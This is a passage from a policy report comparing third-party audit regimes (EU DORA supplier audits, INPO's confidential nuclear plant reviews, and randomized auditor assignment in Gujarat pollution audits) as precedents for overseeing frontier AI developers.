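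No bank can easily inspect such a supplier on its own. The ECB's *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* (2025) warns that the market is highly concentrated, many providers use proprietary technology, and cloud services are hard to monitor and audit. Providers also have their own suppliers, and Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing* gives an average of four subcontractors for each main contract.

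The provider usually hires an accounting firm to write a SOC 2 report, which gives the auditor's opinion on the provider's controls, and sends the same report to every customer. This saves everyone a lot of work, but if the auditor overlooks a weakness, all the banks that rely on the report overlook it too.

### The eight conditions in Article 8

Delegated Regulation 2024/1773 sets out what a bank's policy must require when a supplier supports a critical or important function, such as payments. Under Article 8, reproduced in the European Commission's *Full Text of CDR 2024-1773* (2024), the contract must give the bank the right to obtain information, inspect, audit and test. The bank can use four methods:

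- its own audit, or one by an auditor it appoints;
- where appropriate, a pooled audit, which several customers of the same supplier organise together;
- where appropriate, a certificate from a third party, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate;
- where appropriate, an audit report that the supplier provides, such as a SOC 2 report.

The bank may not "over time rely solely" on certificates and suppliers' reports. The wording resembles the EU's rule against relying "solely or mechanistically" on credit ratings and is similarly vague. Article 8 does not define how long "over time" is, or how much other evidence a bank needs. Under the article, the bank keeps ultimate responsibility whichever method it uses, so a certificate creates no presumption like the one in Belgium.

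A bank may use certificates and suppliers' reports only if the bank meets eight conditions. For example, a bank that runs its payment system on a cloud provider's servers must meet these conditions to use the SOC 2 report it receives every year.

| Condition for the bank | What it means for the payment system |
|---|---|
| 1. It is satisfied with the supplier's audit plan | The bank finds out what the accounting firm will examine and when, and objects if the plan omits services it uses |
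| 2. It ensures that the report covers the systems and key controls it has identified, and that relevant regulatory requirements are met | The bank lists what its payments depend on, such as a database, encryption keys and two data centres, and compares the list with the report |
| 3. It thoroughly assesses the content on an ongoing basis and checks that the report is not obsolete | Someone reads the test results, including the failures. A report covering the year to September is no evidence about a system installed in November |
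| 4. It ensures that future reports cover key systems and controls | If the bank moves its payments to a new database service, it makes sure that next year's report includes that service |
| 5. It is satisfied with the auditor's aptitude | The bank checks that the accounting firm has the right licence and people who understand cloud systems |
| 6. It is satisfied that the auditor follows widely recognised standards and tests whether key controls work in practice | A type 2 report can qualify. A type 1 report, which covers only the controls' design, cannot |
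| 7. It has a contractual right to request changes in the report's scope, within reason | After a failed backup, the bank can ask the provider to add the backup system to the next report |
| 8. It has a contractual right to carry out individual and pooled audits at its discretion, and uses it at the agreed frequency | If the contract provides for an audit every three years, the bank sends auditors or joins other customers in sending them |

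If the report uses the carve-out method and omits a subcontractor's controls, the second condition means that the bank needs other evidence about them.

The eighth condition is the most demanding. Read strictly, it bars a bank from using the SOC 2 report at all if the bank never carries out the agreed audits. However, Article 8 sets no minimum frequency, so a bank and its supplier could agree on audits so rare that the condition has little effect. Several other conditions only require the bank to be "satisfied", which leaves the judgement to the bank, and the bank would have to pay for any further checks.

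### Pooled audits and reluctant suppliers

In a pooled audit, the customers choose the auditors, who can be their own staff or an outside firm, whereas the supplier chooses the firm that writes its SOC 2 report. Ten banks together can also afford better specialists than one bank can, and the supplier hosts one visit instead of ten.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and ESMA oversee DORA and publish answers to questions about how to apply it. One question was whether financial firms that jointly own their technology supplier must each still audit it if an independent firm does so regularly on behalf of them all. In the case that prompted the question, the supplier's general meeting, made up of the owners' representatives, would approve the choice of auditor.

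EIOPA's *DORA 252* allows pooled audits if the auditors are competent and suitably independent. Each firm's management body remains ultimately responsible for approving the auditor and for the frequency, scope and method of the audit. Each firm must also keep the right to request changes and to carry out its own audit if it thinks that would be better, so a majority of the banks in a pool cannot decide for one that considers the joint audit inadequate.

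Other answers deal with suppliers that try to limit audits. ESMA's *Audit frequency limitations* (2025) allows a contract to limit how often the bank can audit, for example to once a year, but only if the supplier has not imposed the limit. The bank must also be able to carry out an extra audit when it needs one, for example if it doubts that the supplier is performing the contract.

A mobile network operator that also sells cybersecurity services also questioned whether it had to accept DORA's contract terms, given that it was already subject to NIS2. EIOPA's *3501* states that a supplier's status under NIS2 makes no difference and that no other contract or policy may limit the bank's audit rights. By the same reasoning, a supplier in Belgium could not use its presumption of conformity under NIS2 to refuse a bank's auditors.

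These answers are clear about the bank's duties, but the bank still has to negotiate the clauses. Losing one medium-sized customer would probably hurt a large cloud provider less than moving would hurt the customer. Risk.net's *Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights* reported in 2025 that banks were having trouble with these negotiations. One bank's head of cyber and technology risk said that DORA had come "slightly too early for its time". The common rules should help somewhat, because a supplier cannot easily refuse terms that all its European banking customers have to request.

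### Public oversight of the largest suppliers

DORA also lets the three authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a guide to this work, explains how they choose them. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, which reach the European authorities through national supervisors. The authorities then apply eleven criteria to the data, covering:

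- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important its financial customers are;
- how much those customers depend on it for critical functions;
- how easily they could replace it.

A supplier has six weeks to respond to the assessment before the authorities decide. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. ICTTF's *DORA* also names Accenture, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix and Fidelity National Information Services.

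One of the three authorities serves as each company's lead overseer, alongside a team of examiners that includes staff from national supervisors. The overseer and examiners can request documents, open investigations and inspect the company. If a company ignores a formal request or answers it incompletely, the overseer can impose penalty payments.

The companies pay the supervisor fees that cover the full cost of the oversight, but they cannot choose their examiners or replace them with more lenient ones. The IMF recommends a similar arrangement for Swiss bank audits.

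The overseers' regular monitoring is mainly desk work, for which they use documents such as the company's own security test reports, risk reports and audited accounts. Private evidence therefore also influences which problems the authorities investigate. Inspections can go much deeper, but the overseers have 19 large companies to cover and have to be selective.

The overseers' recommendations are not binding, but under DORA an overseer can publicly name a supplier that fails to give an adequate reason for rejecting one, and national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service. Banks must also take the findings into account. KPMG's *Critical ICT providers DORA* explains that supervisors must tell affected firms about the risks found at a supplier, and expect the firms to include them in their own risk management. A bank can then compare those findings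 with what it had concluded from the supplier's SOC 2 report.

How well this will work for American companies is less certain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. WatersTechnology's *Cyber audit leaves Eiopa with a credibility problem* reports that an audit found weaknesses in data and IT security management at EIOPA, one of the overseers, which led to accusations of double standards. EIOPA's inspections can still be useful, but the competence of public examiners needs checking too.

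Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list now, but officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. A supplier can also apply for designation itself. It pays a fee, and the authorities take six months to assess the application.

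This would give European officials a right to enter a frontier developer's premises and demand records, which is more than a private certificate gives them. But the oversight covers only the risks that suppliers pose to financial firms, not problems with their services to other customers. An overseer could ask what happens to a bank's fraud checks when a model becomes unavailable, or who can read the bank's data. Its remit would generally not include whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

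### Do banks use their audit rights?

No public count seems to exist of how many financial firms audit their technology suppliers under DORA and how many just file the SOC 2 report. The closest figures are older and come from the ECB (2024), which counted about 29,000 contracts for critical functions at large banks. Of these, 3,507 (12%) did not comply with the EBA's outsourcing guidelines. About 60% of the non-compliant contracts (2,123) had not been audited in the past three years, and 741 had also had no risk assessment in that time.

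Lapses were common among the non-compliant contracts, but these figures don't cover how often banks audited suppliers under the other 88%. It is also unclear whether a bank could count a supplier's own report as an audit. The ECB notes that the causes of non-compliance can't be determined from its data. A year later, the non-compliant share had fallen by two percentage points to 9.9% (ECB, 2025), so banks were improving before DORA took effect.

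Evidence from smaller firms is less encouraging. Mondaq's *Not just a box ticking exercise* summarises a review by Malta's financial regulator, which found that firms often did not supervise their technology suppliers in detail, that their risk assessments were at times superficial, and that most had no established programme for testing their resilience. Malta's market is small and may not be typical, but a firm that lacks the staff to test its own systems is unlikely to send auditors to a cloud provider.

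Supervisors may also have started with the easier checks. EY, which advises firms on DORA, says supervisors are moving from checking whether firms have a suitable framework to checking what they do in practice. If so, a bank could have satisfied its supervisor at first with a good policy and the correct contract clauses, but will now have to show how it used them.

Accounting firms are selling suppliers more detailed reports. KPMG's *DORA assurance ITC providers demonstrate digital operational resilience* recommends "SOC 2+" reports, which can be aligned with DORA's requirements. KPMG has an interest in promoting these reports, but they could be a real improvement if they cover the systems that banks depend on. They could also make banks more tempted to skip their own audits, because a report organised around DORA looks like proof of compliance with it.

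Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) reports that almost a third of major incidents came from failures at third parties. According to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, only 10% of incidents concerned cybersecurity, and the main causes were system failures and external events. A SOC 2 report that covers security but not availability would therefore miss many of the problems that banks have. These figures are only a rough guide to the risks, because firms still report incidents inconsistently and two thirds of the major ones caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions.

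PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the authorities also answered a Commission request to assess whether DORA should cover auditors and audit firms. If it did, the firms that write reports on banks' suppliers could come under some of the same rules as the banks.

### Delve and the risk of unreliable reports

Article 8 assumes that a bank can judge a report by reading it and checking who wrote it. The allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up, suggest when this assumption might fail. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company promised to use AI agents to get clients through certification in days instead of weeks or months. In January 2026, Delve told the magazine that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

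IANS Research reports that the whistleblower's accusations also cover ISO/IEC 27001 evidence and the audit firms that Delve's clients used, which allegedly approved the results without proper checks. Inc. reports a further allegation that SOC 2 reports for different companies contained identical wording. These allegations are unproven. Delve denies issuing fabricated reports and says its templates are only starting points. Some repetition would be innocent, since auditors often use standard language to describe standard tests.

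If the allegations are true, a careful bank that uses software from one of Delve's clients for an important function might notice that the auditor had reached a conclusion before the observation period ended, or that it could find little about the audit firm's experience. A large bank with hundreds of suppliers could also compare their reports and find the repeated text, though a small bank with three suppliers probably could not.

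If a plausible report rested on invented evidence, a bank would not discover this even by reading it carefully. It would need to ask for the original records, such as the list of people with access to a system, and compare them with the system itself. The right to audit in the eighth condition matters for this reason, but a bank is more likely to use it on its main cloud provider than on a small software company. The European overseers would not make up for this, because they examine only the suppliers on their critical list.

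IANS Research also warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability and regulatory consequences. Under DORA, a bank cannot transfer its responsibility to the supplier or the auditor. If the software failed, the bank would have to explain to its supervisor why it had trusted the report, and a record of its own checks would put it in a much better position.

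## Nuclear power: the industry's own confidential safety reviews

In American nuclear power, government inspectors may read the industry's own plant reviews but may not take copies, whereas a bank covered by DORA can keep the private report it relies on. The public doesn't see the nuclear reviews. Because these reviews deal with the risk of a catastrophe, they are a closer precedent for frontier AI than a credit rating or a SOC 2 report.

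The nuclear industry's confidential safety reviews began after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough to make a plant safe, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months against objectives more demanding than the law. INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had the power to issue rules, fine plants and license them.

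### Why operators submit to INPO

The best-known study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against the whole industry. Even a careful utility therefore had a financial reason to care how others ran their reactors, and to accept inspection of its own plants in return. Rees describes how INPO also used embarrassment, by telling chief executives the ratings of each other's plants at a yearly meeting. A poor rating was hard to explain away to people who ran reactors themselves.

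A bad review could also affect a plant's insurance terms, because INPO sent its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored group that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement power. According to GAO, the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive the evaluations.

These incentives are better than those of PIP's notified body or the credit rating agencies. A utility can't threaten to switch to a more lenient reviewer, and the other members would suffer if INPO overlooked a dangerous plant. But peer pressure can be slow. Rees reports that INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the top executives left. Rees thought INPO's influence depended partly on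 the NRC's power in the background.

### How far the regulator relied on INPO

Members of Congress asked GAO in 1990 whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. GAO found no evidence that it was. The NRC's resident inspectors at the plants had to read each INPO evaluation, compare it with the NRC's findings and make sure that the utility had reported any serious problem. They could not keep the evaluation or base regulatory action on it. The NRC began requiring them to read every evaluation only in August 1990, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire without reviewing certain INPO reports.

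GAO did find that the NRC relied on INPO in two less obvious ways. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to ten plants to examine how managers controlled safety. From 1982 it sent them to only three to six plants a year, because INPO was making similar and more comprehensive evaluations. The teams were also meant to judge how effective INPO was, so the NRC reduced its checks on INPO partly because it already trusted INPO's work.

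The second concerned warnings. The NRC published about 90 information notices a year to alert plants to possible safety problems, but over two years it dropped about 12 because INPO had already warned the industry about the same problems. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. INPO sent its members a report on the same problem, and the NRC abandoned its draft.

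Plant operators got the warning whether it came from the NRC or INPO, but the public did not. People could still read the utilities' reports of individual incidents, but could not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had covered the subject. That would have taken the agency little extra work, since its staff had already started writing a notice in the valve case.

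### Public Citizen v. NRC and the training rule

The NRC relied on INPO most openly in regulating training. A law enacted in January 1983 gave the agency twelve months to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" establishing "instructional requirements" for plant staff. *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's own history, reports that the agency's staff proposed a rule in February 1984. INPO was already accrediting training programmes, and its retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that a rule would "bring most of the industry accreditation effort to a halt". Industry groups argued that utilities would settle for the legal minimum if there was one. In March 1985 the commissioners instead issued a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation and put off any rule for at least two years.

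Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued. It lost the first case on timing but won the second in April 1990. ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), a summary of the ruling, explains that the federal appeals court in Washington found the phrase "regulatory guidance" ambiguous but the word "requirements" clear. Congress wanted binding rules, and the policy statement was not binding.

Four other judges on the same court disagreed, because the statute said "regulations, *or*" guidance. They let the decision stand partly because they expected the NRC to find a way to write regulations that kept most of its flexibility. The government told the Supreme Court that the NRC hoped to do this while disrupting INPO's programme as little as possible (Justice Department's *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc., Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al*).

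In 1991, NRC staff drafted a training rule covering more jobs than INPO's accreditation programme. The commissioners unanimously rejected it as "highly prescriptive" and told the staff to cover only the jobs in INPO's programme. The final rule, *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993), requires utilities to analyse each job, set learning objectives, teach to them, test the trainees and revise the course. It does not require accreditation, but the NRC announced that it would accept accreditation as "an acceptable means of demonstrating compliance" if the utility carried out the programme effectively, and that it would inspect programmes that weren't accredited. Every licensed plant already had accredited programmes, so the NRC expected the rule to change nothing.

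Public Citizen got its binding rule, but the ruling also gave INPO's accreditation more legal weight. Accreditation by this private body, which the NRC had only endorsed before the case, became the normal way to show compliance with a federal regulation.

The NRC kept some control. It nominates people from outside its staff as voting members of the accrediting board, watches some of the board's meetings and site visits, and reviews changes to the criteria. INPO also let the NRC put the criteria in its public document room, so outsiders could at least read the standard.

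The board can put a training programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC does not automatically treat either as a violation, because INPO's standard is higher than the legal minimum. That is logical, but it means the NRC treats accreditation as evidence of compliance and its loss only as a reason for review. When a programme is on probation, the resident inspector reads INPO's report at the plant. The NRC's own inspection report mentions this review and any significant safety problem but leaves out the programme's accreditation status, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn that a plant has fallen short of INPO's standard.

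### Critical Mass v. NRC: who may read INPO's reports?

INPO also analyses incidents at nuclear plants and sends reports on them to its members. It voluntarily gives the same reports to the NRC, on condition that the agency does not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. The NRC refused, citing the exemption for confidential commercial information.

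Under a 1974 precedent, *National Parks*, such information was confidential only if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future, or to cause the provider substantial competitive harm. The first condition was awkward for the NRC to argue because it conceded that it could legally force the utilities to hand over the reports.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit avoided the difficulty by voting seven to four to change the test. The majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must submit, but held that information they volunteer is confidential if the provider does not normally publish that kind of material. The majority reasoned that people will stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidences. INPO did not normally publish its reports, so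 the NRC could withhold them.

Critical Mass objected that agencies and companies could now keep information secret by agreeing to call it voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority did not decide whether this was true, but answered that nothing in the Act requires an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

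Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on this court, wrote the dissent. She argued that the new test would let a company make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to show a custom, and that no judge would check whether the secrecy was reasonable. INPO's reports and the NRC's response to them, she wrote, would show how well the agency did its job, which Congress had wanted citizens to be able to find out. She also cited a dispute over silicone breast implants in which a lower court, applying the old test, had refused to let the Food and Drug Administration withhold animal tests and complaint surveys that a manufacturer had submitted voluntarily. She warned that the new test would encourage appeals in such cases.

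The best argument for secrecy is that INPO depends on plant workers to describe mistakes frankly, and they may say less if newspapers could print what they said. INPO's officials also told GAO that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet the legal requirements. These arguments are plausible, but the courts never properly examined them. In 1991 a panel of three judges asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. The full court set that decision aside and adopted a new test that did not require such evidence.

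The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Justice Department's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993). In 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Court rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm, so the difference between volunteered and compelled information now matters much less. Later that year, the NRC (2019) answered a request for old INPO reports, at least one apparently from 1981. The NRC asked for INPO's view, and INPO confirmed that it still considered the reports confidential.

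INPO's plant evaluations are even harder for the public to obtain. NRC inspectors may read them but not take copies, so the agency should normally have nothing to release. The disclosure exemption proposed for AI reports raises the same problem, because officials would see evidence that citizens cannot.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving boric acid that ate into the metal. Nuclear Engineering International describes the hole as about four by five inches and six inches deep, through all of the carbon steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water. The corrosion had been visible since at least 1998.

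The NRC's inspectors had missed it too, although the resident inspector was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid in 2000 (GAO, 2004). A second reviewer adds little protection if it shares the first one's mistaken assumption, and the NRC had agreed with the industry's 1993 conclusion that someone would notice leaks of this kind before they did much damage (*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*).

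An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the owner, the NRC and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on experience at other plants (*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*). The criticism presumably applies to INPO, since sharing such experience was one of its main jobs, though the finding refers to the industry as a whole.

The public learned a great deal about the NRC's part in this. An entry in the task force's working notes (NRC, 2002) records that someone knew about boric acid on the lid and did not inspect it. The task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two. There is no comparable public account of INPO's part. Its evaluations of Davis-Besse are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether its reviewers noticed the deposits or how they rated the plant.

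### Does INPO deserve the credit for the safety record?

The overall record is good. SEJ's *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports clear evidence that plants have performed better since 2000.

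It is much less certain how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plants throughout, and it could close a plant, whereas INPO could only criticise. All the utilities joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Serious accidents are also rare enough that several decades without one are weaker evidence than they seem. With INPO's ratings, a researcher could check whether plants with poor ratings later had more trouble, much as Edelman did with privacy seals, but the ratings are confidential. INPO probably made plants safer, given how closely it examined them and how seriously executives took it, but nobody outside the industry can say by how much.

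*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are balking at joining INPO. They could serve as a comparison group for INPO's members, though their designs may differ too much from existing plants for a fair test. In March 2026 the NRC also voted for a leaner oversight system, which together with related changes cuts its baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC cited the industry's improved performance, new technology, a recent law and an executive order. If that improvement is partly due to inspections, cutting them could reverse some of it.

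### Could AI companies copy INPO?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission, said the commission might propose a similar body for offshore drilling. He said it would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) applies lessons from nuclear power and aviation to AI. It argues that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in reducing the risks of frontier models, because the companies have expertise and resources that others lack. It discusses two consortia that could take on some of this work, the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium.

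A disaster caused by one AI company's model would probably bring strict rules for all AI developers, so they have some shared interest in safety. But most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and a detailed safety review could reveal how a rival trains its models. A company might also hope to gain from a competitor's accident, at least if the accident was small.

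INPO also had reviewers who had run similar reactors and a long series of minor failures to learn from, such as the badly adjusted valves. Reviewers of frontier models have a much shorter record. At Peach Bottom, managers ignored INPO for years, and the plant stopped only when the NRC ordered it to. An AI version of INPO would face the same problem with a stubborn developer, unless a public authority had its own inspectors and the power to halt the work.

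## An experiment on who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat

The owner of a nuclear plant cannot replace INPO, but PIP could have replaced TÜV Rheinland, and Swiss banks can replace their audit firms. When a private check fails, critics often blame the client's freedom to replace the auditor. A single scandal can't show how much that freedom matters, because nobody sees how the same auditor would have behaved under other terms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested how auditors behave under different terms, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

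### The audits before the experiment

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Its inspections seemed to be failing, so in 1996 the state's High Court required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a private audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

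The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most reports only a cursory review. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

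### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In 2009 and 2010, the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
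- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

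Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty in both groups. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants.

### How much more honest the reports became

The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit. The figures for the new system follow from the researchers' estimates.

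| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference: false "compliant" readings | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. All the firms held the regulator's certification, which evidently was not enough to make them report honestly when their clients paid them.

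### Why readings clustered just under the limit

The falsification was clearest in the readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, where the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. In the repeat measurements, 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were above the limit.

The true readings did not cluster under the limit, which rules out two innocent explanations for the cluster in the reported readings. Plants might do just enough to comply because cleaning equipment costs money, or a regulator under pressure from industry might set the limit at a level that most plants can barely meet. In either case, the true readings would have clustered under the limit too.

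The auditors appear to have made up many of the numbers. A figure just under the limit let the plant pass and probably attracted less attention than a very low one. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Inventing these figures didn't help the client, but it saved the auditor the cost of taking and analysing a proper sample. Under the new system, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, so some of them continued to invent figures.

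Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a similar break in vehicle emissions tests, where the number of results dropped abruptly at the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. A regulator can easily look for such patterns, but only if it receives the readings, because a certificate that records only a pass would not show them.

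### The effect on pollution

Plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

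The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was probably small because the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties, closure warnings and cutting off a plant's utilities, for moderate violations. Plants at up to 1.5 times the limit faced these penalties in less than 10% of cases, and plants at more than ten times the limit in over 70%. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest report, and they were the ones that cleaned up. As with FINMA's findings at Credit Suisse, better evidence achieved little where the regulator did not act on it.

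Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. The sample was too small to test random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements separately.

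The researchers argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could just keep the extra money. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, even with some checks. And a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody was likely to repeat the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from economic theory, not from the trial's results.

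There is some separate evidence on two of the parts. The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest, and reported pollution at the affected plants then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a downward trend, while the other plants showed no such jump. The bonus is the most likely reason, although the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year. Repeat measurements may also improve accuracy on their own, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise visit from the colleges.

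The trial is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more honest, but much weaker evidence for any single reform, such as paying auditors from a central fund while companies still choose them.

### What a pass is worth

An official who relies on a certificate wants to know how likely a company is to be sound, given that it passed. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(sound | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

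Here p is the share of companies that are sound, s is the share of sound companies that pass, and f is the share of unsound companies that pass.

In an illustrative case, 60 of 100 companies are sound and all 60 pass, so p is 0.6 and s is 1. If a lenient auditor also passes 80% of the unsound companies, 32 of those 40 get a certificate. The chance that a certified company is sound is then 60 out of 92, or about 65%. An official could have guessed 60% without seeing a certificate, so the audit has added very little. If a stricter auditor passes only 20% of the unsound companies, the chance rises to 60 out of 68, or about 88%.

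The Gujarat figures are close to this example. Suppose auditors passed every reading that was really within the limit. Under the old system, they also passed about 65% of the readings over the limit, and a "compliant" reading was true about 66% of the time. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of the readings over the limit, and a "compliant" reading was true about 92% of the time. If auditors wrongly failed some readings within the limit, the 66% and 92% would both be lower. A small part of the improvement came from the plants being somewhat cleaner under the new system.

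If f is higher than s, a pass is a bad sign, as Edelman found with TRUSTe's seal.

The formula has two drawbacks for a regulator. It treats all unsound companies alike, so a plant just over the limit counts the same as one at ten times the limit. Regulators also rarely know f. It could be measured in Gujarat only because someone repeated the auditors' work.

### Car inspections in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price, but drivers choose the garage. A garage that fails a car risks losing the driver's repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more competitors were more lenient.

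They were, though the effect was small. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed, each additional competitor led to roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed getting through. The researchers estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

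Several details make it unlikely that cars in busy areas were simply in better condition. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had a clear effect on cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose test was easier to manipulate, and almost none on newer cars. New garages, which most needed customers, reacted more strongly to competition than established ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot definitively call the relationship causal, because garages choose where to open.

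The study supports the idea, in a rich country and a different industry, that inspectors become lenient when customers can choose them. It also suggests that a fixed fee is not enough to prevent this, because New York's garages had one and still competed by passing cars. Official checks did not remove the problem either, although the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, at least one for each garage.

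### Hospitals with private and state inspectors

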